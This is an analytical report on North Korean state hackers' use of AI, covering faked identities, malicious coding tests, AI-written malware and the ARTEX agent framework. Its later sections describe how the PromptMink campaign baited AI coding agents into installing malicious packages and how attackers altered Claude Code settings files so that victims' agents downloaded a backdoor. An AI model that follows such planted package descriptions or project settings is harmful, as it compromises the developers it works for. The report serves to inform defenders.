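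The workers have also moved into other kinds of jobs. In February 2026, an Australian healthcare company learned that three employees were probably North Koreans posing as Chinese, according to findings by the security firm Huntress reported in The Hacker News. Two of their passports resembled each other, and the electronic bills they submitted as proof of address contained strange wording. In another case, the suspected worker had a job in sales and marketing. AI may make such moves easier, because a worker can ask it about an unfamiliar field, but Huntress's evidence doesn't show that these workers did so.

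### How often do they fake faces and voices?

A face-swapping program finds the face in a picture and works out its angle and expression. A neural network trained on pictures of another person then draws that person's face in the same position, and the program blends it into the original. For a résumé photo, the user needs only one good result and can try as often as necessary. A video call typically has about 30 frames a second, so the program has about 33 milliseconds for each. Errors are also more likely to show when the person turns sideways or puts a hand in front of their face.

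Microsoft says that Jasper Sleet used voice-changing software to mask accents in interviews, but it doesn't name the software or say how well it worked. The simplest voice changers raise or lower the pitch, which disguises the speaker but leaves the accent intact. Software that hides an accent also has to change the pronunciation.

The evidence is much better for edited photographs than for live video.

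| Technique | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped faces in photos and documents | Microsoft found altered pictures in the workers' own files | Confirmed |
| Voice-changing software in interviews | Microsoft reports seeing it, but gives no number of cases | Confirmed by one company; frequency unknown |
| Live AI video in job interviews | Microsoft lists it among the methods of attackers in general, without a North Korean example | Suspected |
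| AI-generated voice and video from Kimsuky | Microsoft calls it possible, according to IntelFusions | Suspected |
| Face swaps by WaterPlum | IBTimes UK's headline attributes them to the group | Reported, but unclear whether live |

In June 2025, Microsoft said that it had not itself seen attackers combine AI voice and video, but warned that doing so could let North Korean IT workers do their own interviews instead of relying on stand-ins. The FBI and its foreign partners have since said that the workers use AI to hide their identities, but this could refer to photographs and résumés as easily as to live video.

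Workers don't need live face-swapping if they have already put their own face into a stolen identity document, because they can appear on camera undisguised and match it. Huntress investigated a case like this in August 2026. A new employee seemed to have taken a real person's name, birth date and location and substituted a different face. The police had posted that person's details and mugshot online after an arrest.

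In a more ambiguous Huntress case, someone connected a PiKVM to a financial company's laptop and, days later, attached a video capture card, which can feed outside video into a Zoom call as if it came from the laptop's camera. The worker could have used the card to show either a fake face or their real one, since a worker in China who controls a laptop in America needs some way to appear on the call.

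The most profitable video deception that officials have described uses recordings of real people. The FBI calls it FaceStealer and attributes it to Sapphire Sleet. According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), the hackers take over a victim's Telegram or other account and invite the victim's contacts to a video meeting, often to catch up or discuss an investment. The meeting takes place on an imitation of Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, where the contacts see webcam footage of the victim that the hackers secretly recorded during the earlier attack.

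The hackers then fake a technical fault and tell the contact to apply a "fix" that installs malware. The fault presumably also explains why the person on the screen doesn't answer questions. They also record the victim on video for use on the next one. The FBI seized more than 900 of these videos and says the scheme brought in over $400 million in 18 months. That is about $22 million a month, compared with roughly $1.3 million a month for WaterPlum.

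A recording of a real friend, sent from the friend's real account, is probably more convincing than an AI-generated video of a stranger. AI could still improve the scheme by making the recorded face speak, and the hackers now have plenty of footage.

### Why did the IT workers take up AI early?

In March 2026, Microsoft's Greg Schlomer said that Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet had been the first North Korean groups to adopt AI, mainly because of how they are organised. A cell of IT workers can try a new tool without asking permission. Schlomer thought Jade Sleet and Citrine Sleet probably lacked that freedom. A fellow analyst, Vlad H., compared the workers to a start-up, where small teams try something, drop it if it fails and expand it if it works. He also wondered whether experienced malware developers might resist AI out of pride in skills that had taken them years to learn.

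The kind of work probably matters at least as much. The IT workers spend their days writing applications, messages and ordinary code, which language models were already good at in 2024. If a cover letter is poor, they lose one job offer. An intelligence unit that makes a mistake inside a ministry's network may lose access that took months to gain, so it has more reason to be cautious.

Later events suggest that bureaucracy wasn't much of an obstacle. By October 2026 Microsoft rated Jade Sleet's use of AI as highly as that of Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. Microsoft and OpenAI had already caught Kimsuky, an intelligence group, using language models by February 2024. The IT workers may have been the first to use AI widely in their daily work, even if they weren't the first to try it.

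Microsoft may also have noticed the IT workers' use of AI sooner because it could see more of it. The workers look for jobs on LinkedIn and post their code on GitHub, both of which Microsoft owns, and many used Microsoft e-mail accounts. The company would have found far less evidence of a spy who ran a model on a private server.

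## How much of the malware is written with AI?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of North Korean malware that AI wrote. The most detailed evidence concerns one group of cryptocurrency thieves. They used AI to write new tools and build fake companies, but did most of their stealing with older malware that people had probably written. A second campaign used malware that seems to be largely AI-written. There is less evidence about other groups, including Kimsuky.

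The thieves are the group whose staff-tracking database leaked. Hutchins named them HexagonalRodent in April 2026 and judged, with medium-high confidence, that they are part of Famous Chollima. Famous Chollima is CrowdStrike's name for a cluster that includes fake IT workers and several teams of cryptocurrency thieves. Hutchins suspects that HexagonalRodent's members started as IT workers and later moved to malware.

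### The infected coding tests

HexagonalRodent mostly targets Web3 developers, who write software for cryptocurrencies and other blockchain projects. Many of them keep cryptocurrency on their own computers, with much weaker security than an exchange has. The hackers contact them on LinkedIn with a well-paid job offer or advertise fake jobs on careers sites.

The applicant then has to complete a coding test at home. This is normal in the software industry, where employers often ask candidates to fix or extend a small project. The hackers' version works like this:

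1. The applicant downloads the project and opens its folder in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor.
2. The editor can run tasks automatically when someone opens a folder. The hackers have included a task that starts their malware, so the applicant may be infected before reading any code.
3. If the applicant uses another editor or has turned off automatic tasks, a second copy hidden in the project starts when the applicant runs the code.
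4. The malware collects saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the hackers.

Some applicants asked an AI model to check the code first. The best models often found the hidden malware easily, and several applicants publicly exposed the fake recruiters. The hackers responded by asking American AI models to audit their own tests for malware, probably to learn what a cautious applicant's model would detect. To an AI company, such a request looks much like one from an honest developer. Hutchins doesn't report whether the audits helped the hackers hide their malware better.

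The group also used what it stole to reach more developers. On 18 March 2026 researchers revealed that hackers had planted malware in fast-draft, an add-on for code editors. The malware contacted a command server that Hutchins had already linked to HexagonalRodent. Nine days earlier, the group had infected the computer of someone with the same full name as the add-on's developer, so the hackers may have found the developer's login details in the data they stole.

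### What the group used AI for

Expel found the group in October 2025, when BeaverTail, one of the group's malware programs, infected a customer's network. Hutchins traced the command servers and found web panels from which the operators managed their victims. One panel displayed stolen passwords, another let an operator control a victim's screen and mouse, and a third let an operator browse the victim's files. A web panel sends its layout code to any browser that visits it, so Hutchins could rebuild the panels without logging in, using invented data. The operators also accidentally leaked some of their AI prompts.

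| Part of the campaign | Did AI make it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret, the main malware | Probably not the original versions | They are older, and scrambling has removed most clues from BeaverTail and OtterCookie |
| The loader, which starts BeaverTail and OtterCookie | Probably | One version had emoji and comments explaining every step |
| Two new tools, including a panel for reading victims' keystrokes | Yes | Leaked prompts |
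| Portraits of invented executives | In many cases | Hutchins identified many as AI-generated, though others were stolen photographs |
| Company websites | Yes, in at least one case | The site's files came from an AI web-design service |

BeaverTail and OtterCookie steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and let the operators run commands on the victim's computer. InvisibleFerret only lets them run commands. Several North Korean groups use versions of all three. Researchers publicly described BeaverTail and InvisibleFerret in 2023, when language models were much worse at writing long programs, so people probably wrote the original versions of those two.

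The hackers may have used AI to change these programs since then. Hutchins cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that North Koreans had opened accounts, probably to improve all three programs. But Anthropic closed the accounts before anyone had sent a prompt, so the episode is evidence that the hackers wanted to use AI, but not that AI wrote any of the code.

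Hutchins detected the group using Cursor and ChatGPT. The group used Cursor to develop new loaders, according to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*. OpenAI found ChatGPT requests about recovering passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, securing servers and fixing programming problems. Honest users ask about all of these too, but advice on wallet recovery would clearly help a thief open a locked wallet.

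AI also helped the group invent fake employers. Some had a full leadership team, with a LinkedIn account for each member, and the hackers registered one company in Mexico. Hutchins thinks these companies probably caught more applicants than unsolicited LinkedIn messages did. But they took a lot of time to set up, and a single suspicious applicant could expose one. AI therefore helps most by making it less work to replace an exposed company.

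The evidence that HexagonalRodent used Anima, an AI web-design service, is less direct than some reports suggest. Help Net Security lists Anima among the group's tools. Hutchins's example is the website of a supposed company called AI Health Chains, which distributed tests containing BeaverTail and OtterCookie. Other North Korean groups use the same malware, so he couldn't confirm that HexagonalRodent ran the site. He did link the group to another fake company, whose website shared a server with the group's malware controls, but that site was already offline.

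WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions* reported that the group had "vibe coded" almost every part of its campaign, meaning that the hackers described what they wanted and let AI write the code. That description fits the two new tools, which were still being tested, but not the older programs that did most of the stealing.

### What does the $12 million measure?

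The exposed database listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected systems, or nearly ten wallets per system. The wallets that the group recorded in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. That gives two averages:

$12 million ÷ 2,726 systems = about $4,400 per system

$12 million ÷ 26,584 wallets = about $450 per wallet

These averages are rough. Hutchins gives the numbers of systems and wallets for the whole database but the dollar total for only one quarter. If some of the infections were older, the averages for that quarter would be higher. A few wallets probably held much of the money, in which case the typical victim had far less than $4,400 at risk.

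The $12 million is the total held in the wallets, so it is an upper bound on the thefts. Every wallet has a public address, which anyone can use to look up its balance, and a private key, which the owner needs to spend the money. The database recorded addresses and balances but no private keys, so Hutchins couldn't tell which wallets the hackers were able to empty. Many belonged to owners who kept the key on a separate hardware device, so malware on the computer would be unlikely to get the money out.

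Hutchins tried to work out the actual losses but gave up because the wallets held thousands of different tokens on many blockchains and the thieves usually moved money through newly created wallets. He traced funds from at least 13 of the wallets to an address that North Korea is known to operate. That address has received more than $1.1 million since 2023, including about $500,000 in a single month, but some of this money may have come from other campaigns.

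The WaterPlum campaign, which also infected job applicants, reportedly brought in $10.71 million from at least 30,000 devices over eight months, or about $360 per device. At that rate, HexagonalRodent's 2,726 infected systems would have yielded about $1 million, a twelfth of the $12 million headline figure. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since the two groups may have chosen richer or poorer victims. But WaterPlum's total may well include HexagonalRodent's thefts. If it does, HexagonalRodent can't have stolen $12 million in three months unless that total is too low.

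News reports often failed to distinguish money at risk from money stolen. The Record's headline, *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users*, presented Hutchins's maximum as a minimum, although the article gave the figure as "up to $12 million".

### Did AI make the campaign possible?

Hutchins told WIRED he was struck by how AI had allowed the apparently unsophisticated group behind the campaign to steal profitably. This partly reversed his earlier view that AI wouldn't make malware development much easier for beginners, because security products would recognise most of what it wrote. HexagonalRodent got around this problem by attacking individuals, whose computers rarely have the monitoring software that large companies use.

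The campaign was probably profitable even if the group stole far less than $12 million. If it has 31 operators and stole $1 million, each brought in about $32,000 in three months. The operation needed little besides their labour, some servers and a few subscriptions.

It's less clear how much of this was due to AI. The operators already had working malware, and North Koreans were infecting job applicants with it before AI coding tools became good. If Hutchins is right that they started as IT workers, they may also have been competent programmers who lacked experience only in writing malware. He also attributes their success to years of layoffs, which have left developers applying for hundreds of jobs and less inclined to question an offer.

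AI probably made the biggest difference to the work around the malware, such as writing to applicants in English and inventing companies. A group of 31 people could have done this without AI, but it would have reached fewer victims or needed more staff. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many people the group infected before it adopted these tools, and Hutchins doesn't have those figures.

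### Why was the malware hard to detect?

Some applicants opened the infected tests on their work computers. Leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor what programs do on a company's machines, raised alerts only after their makers had added the addresses of the hackers' servers.

Hutchins suggests several reasons, and AI isn't one of them. The group's malware uses Node.js, which runs programs written in JavaScript, and Python. Few malware authors use either, because most ordinary computers don't have them installed. Developers' computers usually do, and a Node.js program reading files there looks like normal work. The hackers also scrambled their code with a commercial tool that honest companies use to protect their programs, so blocking everything scrambled this way would block legitimate software too.

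Hutchins thinks the hackers got this advantage by accident, because they wrote in the languages their victims used. The advantage came mostly from their choice of victims and would have been just as large if people had written all the code. Help Net Security's headline, which credits AI with helping to create a nearly undetectable attack, is therefore misleading.

He writes that most personal computers have no anti-malware product, which probably overstates how exposed home users are, because Windows comes with Defender. But a built-in antivirus program is unlikely to catch malware that the leading corporate products miss.

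### Signs of AI in other groups' code

The backdoor HelloDoor is the clearest published example of possible AI use in Kimsuky's malware. The emoji in its debugging messages make AI use likely, and the spelling mistakes suggest that a person also worked on it.

The rest of the program is very simple. It can change folders, wait, set itself to start with the computer and run whatever command the operators send. Securelist thinks Kimsuky was still early in developing it. HelloDoor is written in the programming language Rust, and the researchers had found no other Rust malware from the group. They see the program's simplicity and the use of Rust as support for their view that AI wrote it. The use of Rust does fit that view, because a model can write Rust for someone who barely knows it. The simplicity is weaker evidence, since a programmer's first attempt in a new language would also be simple.

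Securelist lists six malware families in its account of Kimsuky's recent attacks, but describes traces of AI in only one, HelloDoor. A newer backdoor, httpMalice, can do much more than HelloDoor, including taking screenshots and stealing whole folders. This suggests that Kimsuky tried AI on a side project while continuing to develop its main malware in the usual way. But Kimsuky may also have used AI on the other families without leaving traces. The researchers had also seen similar comments in password-stealing scripts from BlueNoroff, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet.

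Microsoft's claims about Coral Sleet are more confident but harder to check. Since April 2026 the group has used an automated process to insert malware into private GitHub repositories, which only invited people can see. Microsoft considers it highly likely that the group built this process with an AI development platform, according to a summary by IntelFusions. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it is well placed to notice the altered repositories, but that alone wouldn't show how the group built the process. The summary doesn't give Microsoft's evidence for the use of AI.

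If Microsoft is right, AI built the process that delivers the malware, but people may still have written the malware itself. Automation could matter more here than the quality of the code, because a program can insert malware into hundreds of projects, far more than a person could by hand.

### The Rust compromise of August 2026

Sapphire Sleet is suspected of using AI in an attack on Rust developers on 20 August 2026. Programmers build software from packages that other people have written and shared, and one popular package can end up in thousands of products. An attack through such a package is called a supply-chain attack.

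The hackers took over the account that published arrayref, a small Rust package. In *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref*, McCarthy and Read (2026) found some version of the package in more than 35% of the computing environments they examined. The hackers released a new version that relied on a second package, whose name resembled that of a well-known one. Arrayref had never relied on another package in its ten-year history. When a developer's computer built software with the new version, a script in the second package downloaded and ran malware, even if the developer never ran the finished program.

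The hackers also withdrew arrayref's most recent genuine versions, which would steer new projects towards the malicious one. They then did the same to two other packages from the same author. *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) reports that the Rust security team received a warning about the second package at 7:15 UTC, the same minute the malicious arrayref appeared. The three altered packages stayed online for 86 to 107 minutes.

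That probably limited the damage. Developers who had arrayref installed were at risk only if their computers fetched the new version during that time, and many projects keep using the same version until someone updates it. The Rust team advised developers to check whether their computers had downloaded any of the malicious packages.

The evidence of a link to North Korea is fairly good, because the attackers' servers overlapped with those from earlier North Korean supply-chain attacks. The evidence that the attackers used AI is much weaker. Microsoft says only that Sapphire Sleet "likely" used AI during the compromise. IntelFusions reports that the malware compiled some of its code on the victim's computer, probably to avoid detection, and that this was a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools.

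An improvement of this kind could come from AI, a new recruit or borrowed code. Malware authors were compiling code on victims' machines long before language models could program. Leftover prompts or AI-style comments would be better evidence of AI use, but IntelFusions mentions neither.

### Malware meant for AI coding agents

In a campaign called PromptMink, the hackers used AI to write malware and apparently also tried to get other people's AI agents to install it. Coding agents often choose packages themselves while building a program, so an agent may install a malicious one without the developer ever looking at its name.

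Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, described the campaign for the security firm ReversingLabs and attributed it to Famous Chollima. The hackers had published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, mostly on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. They used two layers:

1. A bait package offers useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contains no malware. Its description praises how well it does its job.
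2. The bait relies on many other packages. Most are popular and harmless, but one or more contain the malware.
3. When npm removes a malicious package, the hackers publish the same code under another name and update the bait to use it.

The bait can keep its good reputation while the hackers replace the malware behind it. In October 2025, they replaced a removed package the same day with another containing the same code.

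Strong evidence indicates that AI wrote much of the malware. One package's description file still contained a language model's question about whether to disguise that file too. The hackers also released several versions with long, explanatory comments. Pezo concluded that they had generated PromptMink from scratch with language models rather than adapting it from BeaverTail or OtterCookie. This makes PromptMink the best-documented North Korean malware family written mostly by AI.

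The hackers also changed the malware quickly. It started as a 5.1 KB script that stole files likely to contain passwords and keys. In February 2026 they hid the script inside a complete copy of the Node.js software, which increased its size to about 85 MB. A file that large looked suspicious in a small package, so in March they switched to compact programs written in Rust. By then the malware could also copy entire projects and give the hackers lasting remote access to the computer. AI probably made it easier to rewrite the same functions in three programming languages, a task models do well.

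Pezo found two cases in which an AI agent used the bait. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. On 28 February a developer's project for an automated trading agent added the same package. The record of the change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, so Claude helped with the change, but the developer might have chosen the package and asked Claude to add it.

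Pezo says the malicious packages have fooled AI agents more successfully than people. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the comparison may be misleading because agents often leave a public record of what they install, in posts or in a project's history, while people usually tell nobody. The hackers also may not have had agents in mind from the start, since a flattering description of a package appeals to human developers too.

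The idea is still plausible, and it would let the hackers test their deception in advance, which they can't do with a person they plan to deceive. They can give a popular coding agent a typical task, see which package it chooses, and rewrite their own package's description until the agent chooses theirs. Other people's copies of the same agent will then tend to make the same choice.

In November 2026 Google described a different way to exploit coding agents. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that a suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had broken into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the hackers then changed the settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in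 the victims' private code repositories so that the agent downloaded a backdoor.

These hackers misused a feature that lets a project's files control the developer's tools, as HexagonalRodent did with automatic editor tasks. They didn't have to persuade the model that a bad package was a good one. A more sceptical model might avoid PromptMink's bait, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an attack that works through its own settings.

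## Do AI agents carry out the attacks?

None of the documented cases shows an AI agent running a North Korean intrusion from start to finish. But agents already do parts of the work, and two North Korean groups now use a tool that could do much more. The main difference between the cases is who chooses the next step. There are roughly three degrees:

1. Assistance: a person asks a model for help, reads the answer and decides what to do with it, like the Kimsuky operator who asked ChatGPT about Microsoft Defender.
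2. A bounded task: a person gives an agent a job with a clear end, such as building a website, and the agent chooses the steps.
3. An autonomous intrusion: a person sets a goal, and the agent chooses the methods, reacts to what it finds and continues into the victim's network with little direction.

Ordinary automation differs from an AI agent, which decides what to do next. The scheduled task in Operation GitPower contacted GitHub every half hour with nobody present, but it always did the same thing.

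Microsoft's October ratings measure how widely a group uses AI, not how much the AI does by itself. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft put Jasper Sleet in the highest of four categories because the group uses AI throughout its work, but nearly all of that use is to assist people. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are one category lower, yet they use the tool that can do the most by itself.

### Coral Sleet's workflow

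In March 2026 Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet was using agents for its fake company websites, and also to help set up remote servers and to test and release malware quickly. The workflow that Microsoft called "fully AI-enabled" covers the preparation and delivery of lures. Microsoft said that attackers still chose the targets and decided what to deploy, so Coral Sleet was giving agents a series of bounded tasks rather than having them carry out attacks autonomously.

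AI agents can help a hacking group even if they never enter a victim's network, because they make it faster to replace an exposed company or malware that security products now recognise.

Microsoft also found emoji and chatty comments in Coral Sleet's version of the OtterCookie malware. These suggest that AI wrote some of the code, but they don't show whether an agent produced it or a person copied it from a chatbot.

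At that time, Microsoft had not seen attackers of any nationality use agents on a large scale, mainly because agents were unreliable and risky to use. Attackers who had broken into a network mostly used AI to help them understand it and plan their route through it, but they moved between machines themselves.

### How ARTEX works

By the autumn, some attackers were giving agents much more to do. Many of them used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, as Markovic reported in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook said it owned ARTEX and began selling a version of it. Microsoft doesn't link the company to the attacks.

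ARTEX is not itself a model. The operator connects it to a language model and sets a goal. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, writes that "planner" and "worker" agents then break the attack into steps whose results they can check, choose a tool for each step and report back to the operator. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

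1. The planner divides the goal into smaller tasks.
2. A worker does one task with an existing tool and returns the result.
3. The planner checks whether the task succeeded and revises the plan.
4. The agents continue until they reach the goal, run out of options or the operator stops them.

A conventional scanner can also produce a long list of possible weaknesses, but a person then has to read it and decide which to pursue.

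The checking limits how far errors compound over a long attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intrusion takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single unnoticed mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real retries help less, because a method that failed against an updated system will probably fail again. Each attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

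Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and relies on common testing tools. It mainly lets attackers try known methods faster and on more targets, so an organisation that is behind on its updates is at greater risk than one with no known weaknesses.

The results also depend on the model. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network attack, and a group that connected ARTEX to a stronger hosted model would risk losing its account.

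### Chinese and criminal users

Finding ARTEX in an attack reveals very little about who was responsible. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet. Some of these probably belong to honest testers. The original disappeared from GitHub in October, but other people had already copied it, and the research firm Infrawatch has counted more than 130 variants, according to Faisal.

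The best-documented attacks with ARTEX are Chinese. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) describes Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government that had broken into organisations in government, defence, finance and other fields since September. Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases it gained privileged access (control over settings and data that ordinary users can't reach) less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

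In one attack, Storm-0940 tried passwords on many Microsoft 365 accounts and made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. That rate requires automation but not AI, since ordinary scripts have guessed passwords at high speed for years. An agent is more useful after a guess succeeds, when the attacker has to work out what the account can access.

Markovic also reports a faster attack, without naming the group. An AI agent searched GitHub for login secrets, which developers sometimes leave in public code by mistake. Five minutes later it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attacks like this, in which agents used the stolen secrets to take further actions inside the victims' systems.

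The five-minute case is better evidence of autonomy than the three-hour ones, because a person could review and approve dozens of steps in three hours but could do little more than watch in five minutes. The agent may still have been following a person's detailed plan.

Criminals use ARTEX too. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) says that Storm-3358 began using it against financial organisations in October. Microsoft describes the group only as financially motivated, though Faisal lists it among the Chinese groups.

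### The South Korean bank attacks

The attacks readers are most likely to blame on North Korea took place in late September and early October 2026, when a hacker used ARTEX against South Korean financial firms. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that at least five lenders were affected. According to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank reported 119 and 89 affected customers, respectively.

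The evidence points to someone other than North Korean hackers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) did not identify the attacker, but the firm judged with moderate confidence that they spoke Chinese and probably wanted money. CrowdStrike had found a session in which someone asked Claude Code to write a security researcher's résumé describing the results of the hacking. According to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), the request included an age, an education history and a location in Guangdong province.

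CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, but warned that they don't prove who the attacker is. They can be false, but a hacker who wanted to frame somebody would have had to count on investigators finding the session. On 8 October the police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

The dates don't suggest North Korea either. Microsoft first saw North Korean groups using ARTEX in late October, several weeks after the bank attacks, although the groups may have used it earlier without Microsoft noticing.

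### What Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet did with it

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool, including the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. The six groups used it to speed up their existing work of exploring networks, attacking login details and exploiting flaws in web applications. Microsoft describes the groups together, so its account doesn't show which of these the North Koreans did.

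Neither IntelFusions nor Markovic names a victim of the two groups' ARTEX attacks or says how long a break-in took. The three-hour figure is for Storm-0940, and no group is named in the five-minute case, so neither is evidence of how fast North Korean hackers work.

ARTEX would suit Onyx Sleet in one respect, because the group already relies on publicly known software flaws and agents can search far more places for them than a person can.

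But ARTEX is also easy to detect, which is a bigger problem for spies than for thieves. Suppose it succeeds against 2% of organisations (an invented figure). A group that attacks 500 will break into about ten and may not care which. A group that needs one particular defence contractor's plans has a 2% chance of getting them, and a failed attempt may lead the contractor to tighten its security. Onyx Sleet is therefore more likely to benefit from ARTEX when looking for easy victims than when it has a specific target.

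Less can be said about Pearl Sleet, because so little is public about its usual targets and methods.

### Where the North Korean cases fall

| Group | What the AI did | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky | Answered operators' questions | Assistance |
| Jasper Sleet | Wrote applications, messages and ordinary code | Assistance |
| Jade Sleet and Diamond Sleet | Probably helped invent companies and approach targets | Assistance |
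| HexagonalRodent | Wrote new tools and helped create fake companies | Assistance, perhaps with some bounded tasks |
| Famous Chollima | Wrote the PromptMink malware | Assistance, perhaps with some bounded tasks |
| Kimsuky | Made decoy documents with opencode | Bounded task |
| Onyx Sleet | Very probably made more than 100 lures | Assistance or a bounded task |
| Coral Sleet | Created websites, set up servers and tested malware | Several bounded tasks |
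| Coral Sleet | Probably helped build the process that inserts malware into private GitHub repositories | Unclear, since the finished process may not use AI |
| Sapphire Sleet | Probably helped with the Rust compromise | Unclear |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Victims' own coding agents downloaded a backdoor | Bounded task |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Ran ARTEX | At least a bounded task; possibly more |

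Coding tools account for much of the uncertainty. A person can use Cursor to ask about one line of code or to have an agent write a whole program, and the finished malware may look the same either way. Kimsuky's server also held libraries for building agents, but Genians found no finished tool, so there is no agent whose autonomy can be judged.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is an unusual case because the agents belonged to the victims. The hackers decided in advance what these agents would download, so the agents needed almost no independent judgement. Reddy reports that the hackers combined this method with AI-assisted social engineering.

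### Are people still in charge?

Microsoft judged in its October report that people still direct North Korean operations, which are not fully autonomous. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft also saw the quick adoption of ARTEX as a sign that North Korean hackers will start using new AI tools as soon as they appear.

These two judgements are compatible, partly because "directed by people" can describe both an operator who approves every step of an attack and one who sets a goal in ARTEX and comes back three hours later.

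The judgement about human control may also soon be outdated. Microsoft published it on 29 October, after watching the two groups use ARTEX for at most a week or two, so the judgement rests mostly on earlier operations, in which AI did more limited work.

North Korean hackers' early use of ARTEX doesn't show that they had special foresight, or that the tool worked well enough for them to rely on it. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet appeared among its users about three months after its release, which is fast for a government organisation. But the tool was free, Storm-0940 was using it by September, and the bank attacks had already made it national news in South Korea by early October.

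People will probably remain involved in the attacks. IntelFusions notes that most North Korean activity still depends on social engineering and false identities. ARTEX automates technical break-ins, so it doesn't replace the operator who spends weeks winning a diplomat's trust or the worker who attends a job interview. Other agents could take over some of the correspondence, but they would need to keep their story consistent while writing to someone who may become suspicious.

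Better evidence could come from an attacker's own ARTEX server, if investigators obtained one that still had its records. They could compare the agents' plans with the operator's instructions and count how often a person intervened.

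## Is AI use increasing, and are the attacks more successful?

The August warning claimed that North Korean hackers increasingly use AI and that this makes their attacks smarter and more deceptive. The evidence that they use it more is fairly good, although nobody can say how much more. It is much less clear that their attacks succeed more often. The thefts that brought in most of the money depended on deceiving a few well-placed people, which the hackers were already doing before ChatGPT.

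### What companies have reported since 2024

The public record begins on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had caught several governments' hackers using language models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) named one North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, Microsoft's name for Kimsuky. The group had used the models to find experts on North Korea's defence and nuclear policy and to write phishing messages, NK News reported at the time. One expert called this "frightening", but the two companies had not found a significant attack that used the models they monitored.

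Later reports described a wider range of uses.

| Published | By | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Kimsuky researched targets and wrote phishing messages with language models |
| June 2025 | Microsoft | Remote IT workers altered photographs and disguised their voices |
| September 2025 | Genians | Kimsuky forged a picture of a military identity card |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | Coral Sleet used agents to create fake company websites and test malware |
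| April 2026 | Hutchins | HexagonalRodent wrote new hacking tools and invented employers |
| August 2026 | Genians | Kimsuky had installed programs for running local models |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet used the hacking agent ARTEX |

The best evidence of growth comes from tools with a known release date. ARTEX came out in July 2026, so no North Korean group can have used it in 2024. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet might have switched to it from an older AI tool, but none of the earlier reports in the table describes either group using a similar one.

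Publication dates are a poor guide to when a group started using AI. Genians announced in August 2026 that Kimsuky had set up GPT4All, but the version the operators ran came out no later than October 2024, so they may have installed it almost two years before anyone reported it.

Microsoft's high rating of Jade Sleet in October isn't clear evidence of growth either. Its analyst Greg Schlomer had doubted in March that the group could adopt AI early, but he was explaining on Microsoft's podcast why other groups had started first, and had not measured what Jade Sleet was doing.

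### Microsoft's four-stage scale

In its October report, Microsoft rated the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale and concluded that their overall use of AI was high. IntelFusions lists each group's stage.

| Stage, from highest to lowest | Groups | An example of what Microsoft saw |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Jade Sleet posed as three companies in five days |
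| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Onyx Sleet made more than 100 PDF lures |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | None |

At the "operationalized" stage, AI is part of a group's whole workflow. At the "emerging" stage, a group is only experimenting.

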